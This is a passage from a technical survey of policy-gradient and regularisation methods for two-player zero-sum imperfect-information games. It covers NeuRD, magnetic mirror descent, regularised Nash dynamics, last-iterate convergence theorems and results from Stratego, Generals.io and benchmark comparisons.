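With a neural network, the program multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the logit instead of the gradient of the probability. The method is named after replicator dynamics, a model in evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads through a population at a rate proportional to its payoff minus the average payoff.

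The effect is largest for rare actions. Suppose there are two actions, the first has just become better by 1, and the step size is 0.1. The number of steps needed to bring its probability back up to 1/2 is:

| Starting probability | Softmax policy gradient | NeuRD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 67 | 22 |
| 0.01 | about 540 | 46 |
| 0.001 | about 5,070 | 70 |

Hennes and colleagues give an example based on Matching Pennies. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner wins by matching. Always playing tails would earn 0.2 per round. With the softmax policy gradient, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the step size is tuned for each length of game. When they add a third action that always loses, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

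This happens because the policy learned in the first phase to play heads, and it still does so almost every time when the opponent switches to tails. The logit for tails rises slowly because tails has a low probability. The logit for heads also falls slowly, because the policy's average payoff is now close to −1 and heads is hardly worse than that average. With the useless third action, the gap between heads and tails closes even more slowly. Under NeuRD, the logit for tails rises at full speed from the first round after the switch.

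When the policy is tabular and there is a single decision, NeuRD is the same as Hedge, an older algorithm that gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the step size times the action's total past payoff. Each NeuRD logit is the step size times the difference between the action's total past payoff and the sum of the policy's average payoffs from each round. That sum is the same for every action, so it cancels in the softmax.

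For a full game tree, Hennes and colleagues multiply each NeuRD update by external reach. The result is CFR with Hedge in place of regret matching, so CFR's guarantee applies. With a suitable constant step size, a player's total regret after T iterations is at most

|S_i| Δ √(2T ln |A|)

whatever the opponents do, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average policies converge to an equilibrium. For player 1 in the bluffing game, the bound on average regret is about 14/√T, slightly better than the 17/√T for regret matching.

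The guarantee applies to tabular policies with exact values. The neural network version samples games with the current policies and updates the information states that come up. On average, this weights each update by full reach, which includes the player's own reach, so the proof does not cover it. Repeated advantages can also push logits towards infinity, so the program skips any update that would take a logit outside a fixed range.

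The clearest test of the change used tabular policies in Leduc poker. Hennes and colleagues compared NeuRD with softmax policy gradient, using counterfactual values, correct policy averaging and the same nine step sizes for both. The methods differed only in the factor π(a | s), which NeuRD omits. NeuRD approached equilibrium faster and got closer to it. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the average NeuRD policy kept improving while the average softmax policy levelled off.

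"Neural Replicator Dynamics" also reports experiments with neural networks on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 40 random starting points for each method. All the payoffs were reversed twice during training, without resetting the policies, to make the opponent's behaviour even less stable. NeuRD converged faster in all three games and had the lowest final NashConv. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the regulariser, which was added because averaging neural network policies is difficult.

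Reversing the payoffs favours a method that recovers quickly, so these results are better evidence about adaptation than about ordinary self-play. The games are also small, with between 12 and 2,124 information states, and the only baseline was the softmax policy gradient. The tabular experiment in Leduc poker is stronger evidence that the factor π(a | s) does harm in games, because its payoffs stayed fixed.

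## Whether players who all follow their gradients reach equilibrium

Two players who both follow their gradients can go round in circles and never reach an equilibrium. The bluffing game shows this when player 1 always enters and always bets with High (e = h = 1), as at equilibrium. The slopes in e and h are never negative at these values, so e and h stay at 1 and only b and c can change. Their slopes are

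(2 − 3c)/2 for player 1's b

(3b − 1)/2 for player 2's c

Both gradients are zero at the equilibrium, b = 1/3 and c = 2/3. From anywhere else, the players keep adjusting to each other. If player 1 bluffs too often, player 2 starts to call more. Once c passes 2/3, bluffing becomes worse than checking, so player 1 bluffs less. Once b falls below 1/3, calling becomes worse than folding, so player 2 calls less, and bluffing becomes better than checking again when c drops below 2/3.

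### Circles and spirals

Write x = b − 1/3 and y = c − 2/3 for the distances from equilibrium. If the players take infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −3y/2 and y at the rate 3x/2. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate

2x(−3y/2) + 2y(3x/2) = 0

The players therefore stay on a circle around the equilibrium. Starting from b = c = 1/2, b swings between 0.10 and 0.57 and c between 0.43 and 0.90.

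Finite steps make this worse, because each one moves in a straight line and lands slightly outside the circle. If both players update at the same time with α = 0.1, every step multiplies the distance from the center by √(1 + 0.15²), an increase of about 1.1%. A full lap takes about 42 steps and ends 60% further out. Eventually b reaches 0 or c reaches 1. If the program clips the probabilities to valid values, play settles into a permanent loop that keeps touching those limits.

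If the players take turns instead, so that player 2 responds to player 1's new b, they follow a closed ellipse and get no closer to equilibrium on average. A softmax doesn't help either, because with infinitely small steps it bends the circles into other closed loops.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that a similar failure occurs in larger game trees. They study follow the regularised leader, a method that adds up the past counterfactual values at each information state and picks the policy with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that favours random play. With one common penalty, this is the tabular form of neural replicator dynamics with external reach. In a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close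 to its starting point. The proof uses the fact that the volume of any set of starting points stays constant as the players learn, so the set cannot shrink to a single point, and it cannot drift away because the paths are bounded.

The full bluffing game doesn't meet the condition, since leaving and checking with High both have probability 0 when e = h = 1. The probabilities of bluffing and calling still cycle, because both are strictly between 0 and 1 at equilibrium.

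### Why averages converge when policies do not

Over one lap, b returns to its starting value, so the slope that moves it must average zero. That slope is (2 − 3c)/2, so c must average 2/3. By the same argument, b averages 1/3. These averages are the equilibrium policies, although the players' policies keep circling the equilibrium.

With finite steps and no clipping, the slope of b averages (b_T − b_0)/(αT) over T steps. Since b can't change by more than 1, the average of c is within 2/(3αT) of 2/3. This is a simple case of the link between regret and equilibrium from the previous section.

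Averaging policies is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. Storing many copies of the network takes a lot of memory, and Liu and colleagues point out that training a second network to imitate the average adds approximation error. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, also note that if the payoffs change during training, the average still includes policies that suited the old payoffs.

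Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose policies converge without averaging. Last-iterate convergence means that the final policies approach an equilibrium. Best-iterate convergence is weaker and means only that some policies produced during the run get close to an equilibrium.

### A pull towards a fixed policy

A regulariser can turn the circle into an inward spiral. Suppose player 1 maximises

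J1 − (τ/2)(b − 1/2)²

and player 2 maximises −J1 − (τ/2)(c − 1/2)². The extra terms pull both probabilities towards 1/2 with strength τ. At τ = 0.3, they subtract 0.3(b − 1/2) from the slope in b and 0.3(c − 1/2) from the slope in c.

With α = 0.1 and simultaneous updates, the players' distance from a resting point now shrinks by about 1.8% at every step. But that point is b ≈ 0.372, c ≈ 0.692, where the pull cancels the slope of the payoff. Player 1 bluffs slightly too often and player 2 calls slightly too often. NashConv there is 0.032 in the original game, compared with 0.25 at b = c = 1/2.

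A weaker pull gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. The last column gives the number of steps needed to halve the distance to the resting point, with the best constant step size for each strength:

| Strength τ | Final b | Final c | NashConv | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.692 | 0.077 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.372 | 0.692 | 0.032 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.677 | 0.011 | 313 |
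| 0.03 | 0.337 | 0.670 | 0.003 | 3,466 |

Making the pull ten times weaker makes the final NashConv about ten times smaller, but learning takes about a hundred times as many steps. Weaker pulls also require smaller steps. At τ = 0.1, a step size of 0.1 is already too large, and the players spiral outwards again.

Optimism is a different remedy that needs no pull. Each player uses the current gradient to predict the next one, stepping along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the bluffing game with α = 0.1, the players' distance from the exact equilibrium then shrinks by about 1.2% at every step.

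However, optimistic methods rely on comparing successive gradients, and sampling makes that comparison unreliable. If two gradient estimates have independent errors with the same variance, twice one minus the other has five times that variance. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which optimistic methods failed to converge with noisy payoffs, even in one-shot games. In its own tests with sampled games, adding a perturbation to the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm made its final policies much less exploitable.

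### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, build the pull into a method called magnetic mirror descent. At each information state, the new policy π is the one that maximises

Σ π(a | s) q(s,a) − τ KL(π, ρ) − (1/α) KL(π, π_old)

Here KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a | s) log[π(a | s)/ρ(a | s)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, the "magnet". The second limits how far it moves in one step. The solution is

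π_new(a | s) ∝ [π_old(a | s) ρ(a | s)^(ατ) exp(α q(s,a))]^(1/(1 + ατ))

The program adds α q(s,a) + ατ log ρ(a | s) to each logit and divides the sum by 1 + ατ. If τ = 0, this is the neural replicator dynamics update. A positive τ keeps the logits from growing without limit.

For example, if b = c = 1/2 and e = h = 1, bluffing is worth 1/2 more than checking. With α = 0.1, τ = 0.3 and a uniform magnet, the gap between the two logits grows from 0 to 0.05/1.03, or about 0.049, and b rises to 0.512.

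The method comes to rest when

π(a | s) ∝ ρ(a | s) exp(q(s,a)/τ)

at every information state. With a uniform magnet, this is a form of quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often. In the bluffing game with e and h held at 1 and τ = 0.3, the resting point is b ≈ 0.448, c ≈ 0.688. A bluff is then worth only 0.06 less than a check, so player 1 still bluffs almost half the time.

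Sokota and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium in one-shot games, and in game trees if the program works in sequence form. The proof requires a step size α of at most τ/L², where L measures how strongly changes in the policies affect the slopes. Each step then divides a measure of the distance to the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + ατ.

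The proof does not cover the version that updates conditional policies with ordinary action values, which is the one that suits neural networks. In experiments, Sokota and colleagues found that this version also converged in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of Dark Hex.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

Perolat and colleagues put the pull into the payoffs instead. When player i takes action a at s, player i's payoff changes by

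−τ log[π(a | s)/ρ(a | s)]

and the opponent's payoff changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the game remains zero-sum. An action that the player chooses more often than the reference policy does becomes less rewarding, and one that the player neglects becomes more rewarding. If b = 3/4, ρ is uniform and τ = 0.3, every bluff costs player 1 about 0.12 and every check with Low earns about 0.21. On average player 1 loses 0.04, which is τ KL(π, ρ).

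The players then run follow the regularised leader on the changed payoffs. Later papers call the method regularised Nash dynamics. Perolat and colleagues prove that with infinitely small steps, if the program divides each penalty by the external reach of the history, a measure of the distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt), where t is time. This division would make sampled estimates noisy. Without it, convergence is still exponential, but the guaranteed rate is lower because the proof multiplies τ by the smallest external reach that could occur during learning.

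This result applies to conditional policies, but it needs counterfactual values and infinitely small steps. Sokota and colleagues point out that neither their proof nor this one covers finite steps on conditional policies with ordinary action values.

Perolat and colleagues also suggest why the current policies converged in the earlier Leduc poker experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues, even though the theory concerned only the policies' average. The program rewarded randomness, which may have stopped the cycling.

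### Removing the bias

If the pull toward the reference policy stays fixed, the bias it causes remains. One way to remove the bias is to weaken the pull gradually during training, but learning then becomes very slow, as the table above shows. Another is to keep τ the same and change the reference policy. The players learn until their policies stop changing, make the result the new reference policy, and repeat.

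With τ = 0.3 in the quadratic example, each move of the reference policy cuts the distance from the true equilibrium to about a fifth:

| Reference policy (b, c) | Resting point (b, c) | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500, 0.500 | 0.372, 0.692 | 0.046 |
| 0.372, 0.692 | 0.330, 0.675 | 0.009 |
| 0.330, 0.675 | 0.332, 0.666 | 0.002 |

In every round, it takes about 35 steps to halve the remaining distance. To get as close with the reference policy fixed at (1/2, 1/2), τ would have to be about 0.011, and each halving would take about 24,000 steps.

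Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, prove a bound that helps explain this. If the reference policies have exploitability ε, the regularised equilibrium differs from them by at most ε/τ, measured by the regulariser's divergence. If the reference policies are already an equilibrium, ε is zero and the pull does not move them. The bound applies to one-shot games and to sequence-form policies. It can be very loose, as in the first row of the table, where it is 0.83 and the actual divergence is 0.027.

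Perolat and colleagues prove that repeatedly moving the reference policy leads to an exact Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium of the game gives every action a positive probability. They conjecture that the condition is unnecessary. The bluffing game and most poker games don't satisfy it, because some actions are bad. The proof also assumes that the players solve each regularised game exactly before moving the reference policy.

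Holeček and Lisý (2026) write in *NashDreamer* that regularised Nash dynamics provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent has a guarantee only for the regularised equilibrium. This overstates the difference, because it omits the condition on the equilibria. Magnetic mirror descent can also use a moving magnet or a pull towards the magnet that weakens over time. Sokota and colleagues tested both, and the policies kept getting closer to equilibrium, about as fast as with CFR or faster, though CFR+ did best.

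### Hidden concavity

A proof for conditional policies has to account for a payoff that is not concave in the conditional probabilities. The payoff is still linear in a player's sequence-form policy, and each sequence-form policy corresponds to one conditional policy if the player's own reach probabilities are positive. Kalogiannis and Farina call this property hidden concavity.

To see how it helps, let π be player i's current policy and π* a best response to the opponent. In sequence form, the payoff rises at a constant rate along the straight line from π to π*, and the total rise is J* − J. Now translate the start of this line back into conditional probabilities. At information state s, the probability of action a changes at the rate

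[η*_i(s)/η_i(s)] [π*(a | s) − π(a | s)]

where η*_i(s) is own reach under π*. By the chain rule,

J* − J = Σ [η*_i(s)/η_i(s)] Σ [π*(a | s) − π(a | s)] ∂J/∂π(a | s)

The outer sum runs over player i's information states and the inner sum over actions. The gap between the current payoff and the best possible one is therefore a weighted sum of the gains the gradient predicts at each information state.

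At the reference point, player 1's best response is to enter and bet every time. The predicted gain at the entry decision is 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16. At the betting decision with Low, it is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, but the best response reaches this decision twice as often as the current policy does, so the gain doubles to 1/8. The total is 3/16 + 1/8 = 5/16, the gain calculated in the first section.

If a player has n information states, its own reach is at least m at every one, and no predicted gain exceeds g, then the gap between its policy's value and the best value achievable against the current opponent is at most ng/m. A small gradient therefore guarantees a nearly optimal policy against that opponent, a property called gradient domination. The guarantee fails when own reach is zero, as in the zero-reach trap.

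### Keeping own reach positive

The two main convergence theorems both rely on exploration but use different schemes. Liu and colleagues give every action a minimum probability. This keeps own reach positive, but the minimums multiply along a path. With a minimum of 0.05, own reach after twenty decisions could still be as low as 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

Kalogiannis and Farina's scheme keeps own reach at or above γ/n. For γ = 0.05 and n = 1,000,000 information states, the minimum is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is small but does not depend on how many decisions lead to the information state.

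### From one learner to two

Gradient domination alone doesn't prevent cycling. In the bluffing game with e = h = 1, each player's payoff is linear in their own probability, so neither can get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum, but their strategies still cycle forever.

Kalogiannis and Farina therefore add a regulariser that makes each player's payoff strongly concave in that player's own sequence form, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount μ in every direction. Ignoring the limits on the probabilities, this gives

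J* − J ≤ (K²/2μ) × (length of the gradient)²

where J includes the regulariser and K limits how much the conditional policy can change for a given change in sequence form. The inequality is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It means that a player far from the best response always has a steep slope to climb. Exploration is needed here too, because K grows as own reach shrinks.

The players then take turns, and one learns much faster than the other. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves their own payoff against a best-responding opponent. In the bluffing game without the regulariser, if player 2 is the fast learner and e = h = 1, player 1 earns b when b is below 1/3 and (1 − b)/2 when b is above 1/3. This payoff has a single peak, at the equilibrium value b = 1/3.

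### The best-iterate theorem

Liu and colleagues published the first of the two theorems in 2024. Their method, Q-function based regret minimisation (QFR), samples one game per iteration and updates only the information states reached in that game. It combines optimistic updates with three features that the proof depends on.

The first is the choice of value. QFR learns from reach-weighted values, which sampled games estimate without any division by reach probabilities.

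The regulariser also uses full reach. Liu and colleagues' bidilated regulariser weights the penalty at each information state by both players' reach and by chance, so a program can estimate it by adding the penalty each time the information state comes up. The older dilated regulariser weights the penalty by own reach only. At the reference point, it would give player 1's decision with Low a weight of 1/2, although the decision comes up in only a quarter of games, so the program would have to correct for external reach.

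Finally, the learning rate increases with depth in the tree. This limits the changes in own reach that invalidated the 2018 convergence proof. If e changes much more slowly than b, own reach at the decision with Low is almost constant while player 1 learns whether to bluff. The regulariser offsets the remaining change. The proof requires the learning rate at every earlier decision on the path, by either player, to be at most τ times a game-dependent constant times the rate at the current decision.

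Under these conditions, with learning rates proportional to 1/√T, the policies' divergences from the regularised equilibrium over T iterations sum to at most about √T, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors. The average divergence is therefore at most about 1/√T, and at least one policy's divergence is no larger than the average. Because this divergence is at least proportional to squared distance, the bound on that policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many games.

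The theorem doesn't identify the best iterate. Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly during training, but this is impossible in the large games for which sampling is most useful. The regularised equilibrium can also be exploitable in the original game, by up to a constant times τ.

In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of Dark Hex, QFR had lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent and sampled versions of CFR and CFR+. The tests used the same learning rate at every information state, so they suggest that QFR can work without the depth-dependent rates but do not test the theorem as stated. Liu and colleagues attribute QFR's lead over magnetic mirror descent to optimism. Given the failures that Masaka and colleagues describe, optimism may need to be combined with a regulariser when payoffs are noisy.

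### The last-iterate theorem

Kalogiannis and Farina proved the stronger result in 2025. It covers three policy gradient methods:

- stored probabilities with a quadratic penalty
- a softmax with an entropy penalty
- the natural policy gradient, which rescales the softmax gradient to allow for how strongly each logit affects the policy

The natural policy gradient gives the update

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s)^(1 − ατ) exp(α q_τ(s,a))

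followed by an adjustment that keeps every probability above the minimum. Here q_τ is the action value including the penalties. For small steps, this is almost the same as magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet, so the theorem covers a close relative of a method that previously had only experimental support on conditional policies.

The theorem assumes alternating updates with suitable step sizes, each using a large batch of sampled games. It also assumes the exploration scheme, a minimum probability for every action, and a bidilated regulariser. Under these conditions, the last iterate is an ϵ-approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ϵ by deviating. For the two softmax methods, this holds in expectation.

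The number of iterations and the size of each batch are polynomial in 1/ϵ, 1/γ, the number of actions, the reciprocal of the minimum action probability, and 2^D, where D is the height of the tree. The bluffing game has a height of 4, so 2^D is only 16. For a game of 4,000 moves, about the maximum for Stratego, 2^D is about 10¹²⁰⁴.

Kalogiannis and Farina note that the bound is still polynomial in the size of the tree, because the height is typically logarithmic in that size. But for a tree with 10⁵³⁵ nodes, a polynomial bound still allows far more computation than any computer could do. They say their analysis is loose in places and expect that better bounds are possible. The theorem shows that policy gradients can converge in games with hidden information, but it doesn't predict how long a large training run will take.

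### Where the guarantees stop

Both theorems require a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall and policies stored in a table. With more players, one player's loss is no longer a single opponent's gain, so improving against a best-responding opponent need not lead to an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues' continuous-time result extends to some games with more players, such as games whose payoffs are sums of separate zero-sum games between pairs. Without perfect recall, the payoff may not be linear in sequence form, and the argument from hidden concavity fails.

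The softmax theorem is a step towards neural networks, but it assumes a separate logit for every action at every information state, so it does not cover networks in which information states share weights.

Two papers improve on parts of this theory. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) considers one-shot games in which each player sees only the opponent's action and the payoff of their own. With high probability, its algorithm is within about 1/√t of equilibrium after t rounds. This rate matches what averaging can achieve and is the best possible, apart from its dependence on the number of actions. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) extends a related method to game trees. It works in sequence form, where the payoff is linear, and uses importance sampling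 for its estimates. The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Kalogiannis and Farina avoid importance sampling.

Zhang and Stella do without a regulariser. They use the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an old model from evolutionary game theory, in which the probability of each action changes at the rate

A⁺(a) − π(a) Σ A⁺(a′)

where A⁺ is the positive part of the advantage. Actions that are better than average gain probability even if the player has never used them, and the others lose probability in proportion to how often the player uses them. In one-shot zero-sum games, this converges to an equilibrium without a pull to tune or a reference policy to move. But convergence is slower than exponential, and with noisy payoffs the guarantee is only that the policies end up in a region around the equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. Zhang and Stella extend the method to game trees by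 using counterfactual values, so a program that samples single games again has to correct for own reach.

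## How policy gradients have performed in games with hidden information

For about a decade, many researchers expected ordinary policy gradient methods to fail in games with hidden information, because players who follow their own gradients can cycle. So these researchers built neural versions of algorithms with known guarantees, and their papers usually included PPO, a policy gradient method, as a losing baseline. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether PPO does perform worse than these algorithms, in the largest comparison of exploitability so far.

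### The policy gradient hypothesis

Magnetic mirror descent had already done well in smaller tests. PPO works in much the same way, but uses an entropy bonus that rewards randomness instead of a pull towards a reference policy. Rudolph and colleagues therefore proposed that such policy gradient methods, when well tuned, match or beat neural methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games.

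The new tests also suggest why earlier papers might have missed this. Popular software libraries set the weight of PPO's entropy bonus between 0 and 0.01, which suits single-player tasks. In the new tests, weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability, so a researcher who kept the default would have run PPO with almost nothing to stop the cycling.

### Seven thousand training runs

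The usual benchmark, Leduc poker, has only 936 information states, so a program can visit each one many times and learn it almost by heart. Rudolph and colleagues wanted games that force a network to generalise but still allow an exact calculation of exploitability. They wrote software that does the calculation in under two minutes for five games:

| Game | Information states | Equilibrium value to player 1 |
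|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

They compared seven methods. PPO, phasic policy gradient (a relative of PPO) and magnetic mirror descent were the generic policy gradient methods, and regularised Nash dynamics was a less standard one. The other three were NFSP, which is based on fictitious play, ESCHER, which is based on CFR, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which is based on double oracle. Double oracle keeps a growing list of policies, finds an equilibrium of the small game of choosing among them, and adds a best response to that equilibrium.

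For each pairing of a game with a method, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one three times for 10 million steps, a total of 5,250 runs. Most numerical settings could range from an eighth of the default to eight times the default. They then reran the five best combinations for each pairing with ten new random seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 combinations probably owes part of its rank to luck. The final version of the paper gives the total as 7,000 runs.

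The three generic policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability, at roughly similar levels. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did badly except in Dark Hex, where some runs found an equilibrium, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained policies ranked the methods in much the same order.

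PSRO probably succeeds in Dark Hex because, on a 3 × 3 board, the first player can force a win with a fixed plan, even without seeing the opponent's pieces. The first player does not need to randomise, so this game is a weak test of what makes hidden information difficult.

### What the comparison supports

The people who tuned the rival methods had predicted that those methods would lose. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this and published every run. They also checked whether too little training per best response had hurt PSRO, by raising the range for the length of that training twentyfold. PSRO's results got worse, because longer training leaves time for fewer best responses within 10 million steps.

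The choice of default entropy weight favoured the policy gradient methods. Most defaults came from the original software, but this one, 0.05, came from the earlier work on magnetic mirror descent. The search therefore covered 0.00625 to 0.4, and the best values were near the middle. A search starting from the library default of 0.01 would have stopped at 0.08. The rival methods may have equally good settings outside the ranges searched.

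Each rival family also had only one method tested, though PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Preliminary runs suggested that all the methods were still improving at 10 million steps. The ranking also changes with the game. In later tests by Holeček and Lisý on a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, regularised Nash dynamics reached about half the estimated NashConv of magnetic mirror descent, which used fixed settings from the Rudolph study.

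The hypothesis concerns neural methods that learn from sampled games. CFR is still far more accurate when a program can store a table and sweep the whole game. After 512 iterations, a variant called discounted CFR had an exploitability of about 0.001 in Abrupt Dark Hex, while magnetic mirror descent with a network had an approximate exploitability of about 0.20 after 10 million steps. The comparison is good evidence that a researcher with a game too large for a table should try a tuned PPO first, but weaker evidence that no method based on CFR or best responses could do better.

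### Stratego, from DeepNash to Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022, learned the game using regularised Nash dynamics. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues point out, however, that most strong players had left the site by then and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

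DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the training cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on a DeepNash author's recollection that it took two to three months.

The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

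Training used about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000, roughly 1/500 of the computing cost of DeepNash. That figure covers the final training runs but not the experiments that led to them. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the DeepNash code no longer works, so the two programs have never played each other.

### Regularisation and step size during training

Ataraxos starts with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then reduces both. As in the bluffing game, a weaker pull leaves less bias but requires smaller updates, so starting with a strong pull gives faster early progress.

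For the network that chooses moves, the reference policy picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. In training iteration t, the weight of the pull is 0.05/t^0.3. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the network's weights, is 0.5/t^1.1, limited to between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Over a run of about 42,000 iterations, this gives:

| Iteration | Weight of the pull | Learning rate |
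|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00002 |
| 42,000 | 0.0021 | 0.000005 |

The program also clips large changes and penalises movement away from the policy that played the sampled games. Sokota and colleagues compare randomness to an energy reserve. The program stayed underdeveloped if the pull towards randomness weakened too slowly. If it weakened too fast, play improved quickly but lost variety, and the program then had little capacity to learn and was often easy to exploit. Removing either schedule clearly changed the results across three seeds, although Sokota and colleagues did not retune the other settings after each removal.

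### What belief modelling and search add

The policy from self-play is only part of Ataraxos. After self-play training, a second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the visible history. Before each move in a real game, the program samples possible arrangements of those pieces from this belief network, plays out each legal move for up to 40 moves, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. It then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to its policy for the current decision and samples its move from the updated policy.

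The search is therefore one more policy update, with much better value estimates than training could afford. Sokota and colleagues also measured play without it:

| Game and measure | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, Elo rating | 2095 | 2218 |
| Barrage Stratego, wins–losses–draws against Niemeijer | 26–21–3 | 31–14–5 |
| Hanabi, two players, perfect games | 69.6% | 77.5% |
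| Hanabi, five players, perfect games | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| Dou dizhu, points per game against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |

An advantage of 123 Elo points corresponds to a score of about 67% against the weaker side. The program was rated 2148 when it searched with beliefs that assume a randomly playing opponent. Search with these crude beliefs added about 53 points over the network alone, and the learned beliefs added about 70 more, though the error margins are wide. The network alone never played a series against Niemeijer in full Stratego, so nobody knows how much of the 15–1 result depended on search.

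In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, a network trained with policy gradients and playing without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, all of them two-time world champions. Adding search raised its score against Niemeijer from 55% to 67%, counting draws as half, even though he had already played 50 games against the same network.

Search matters much more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With five players, search more than doubles the share of perfect games. Ataraxos set Hanabi records for two to five players and beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. The convergence theorems don't cover either game.

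### Generals.io without search

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used no search. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players expand their territory on a grid, see only the cells near their own, and try to capture each other's base. The program trained using PPO with an entropy bonus, playing only against its current self, and its only reward was the result of the game. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

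The program then played on the public ladder for two months without further training. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. Over a slightly longer period, it beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18. Each turn lasts half a second, so some of its advantage may come from speed and steady attention rather than better strategy. People have more time to think in Stratego, so the Ataraxos result is clearer evidence of strategic skill.

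Straka and colleagues also tested some design choices in Ataraxos. Training only on the quarter of decisions with the largest estimated advantages halved the time per iteration. Playing with a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights gained 65 Elo points on average after the early stages, though the gain had shrunk to 32 by the last comparison. The regret guarantees do not explain this gain, because they concern averages of policies, not averages of weights. Three pairs of schedules for the learning rate and the entropy bonus led to similar strength. This is tentative evidence that the range of a schedule matters more than its shape, since each pair was run only once.

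The program has no separate belief network, but part of its policy network seems to do a similar job. Straka and colleagues found that one attention head, a component that weights different parts of the input, tends to point at the enemy base. After first contact but before the base was visible, the head's strongest signal was within one 3 × 3 block of the correct block on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing.

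### Beating people and being hard to exploit

A policy can earn more than an equilibrium policy against some opponents and still be easier to exploit. In the bluffing game, a player 1 who always enters and bets earns 1/2 against a player 2 who calls half the time, while the equilibrium policy earns 1/3. If player 2 switches to calling every bet, always betting earns 0 and the equilibrium policy still earns 1/3. A tournament against players who call half the time would rank the more exploitable policy above the equilibrium policy.

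Match results can also be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, so beating one opponent does not show that a policy is stronger overall. Exploitability avoids this problem because it is measured against the worst-case opponent, but it does not show how much a policy wins from ordinary ones. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, a policy whose exploitability is low, even if not zero, tends to win reliably in practice.

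The published evidence for Ataraxos and the Generals.io program consists of games against people and other programs. Niemeijer's 20 games, with money for each win and permission to probe for weaknesses, are a better test than a casual ladder, but a much weaker one than a best response, which could take millions of games to learn. A change can also help against one opponent and hurt against others. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps Ataraxos's search close to its move network, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2218 to 1733. They explain that the search overfitted to quirks of the move network, which served as its simulated opponent, and the resulting play failed against anyone else.

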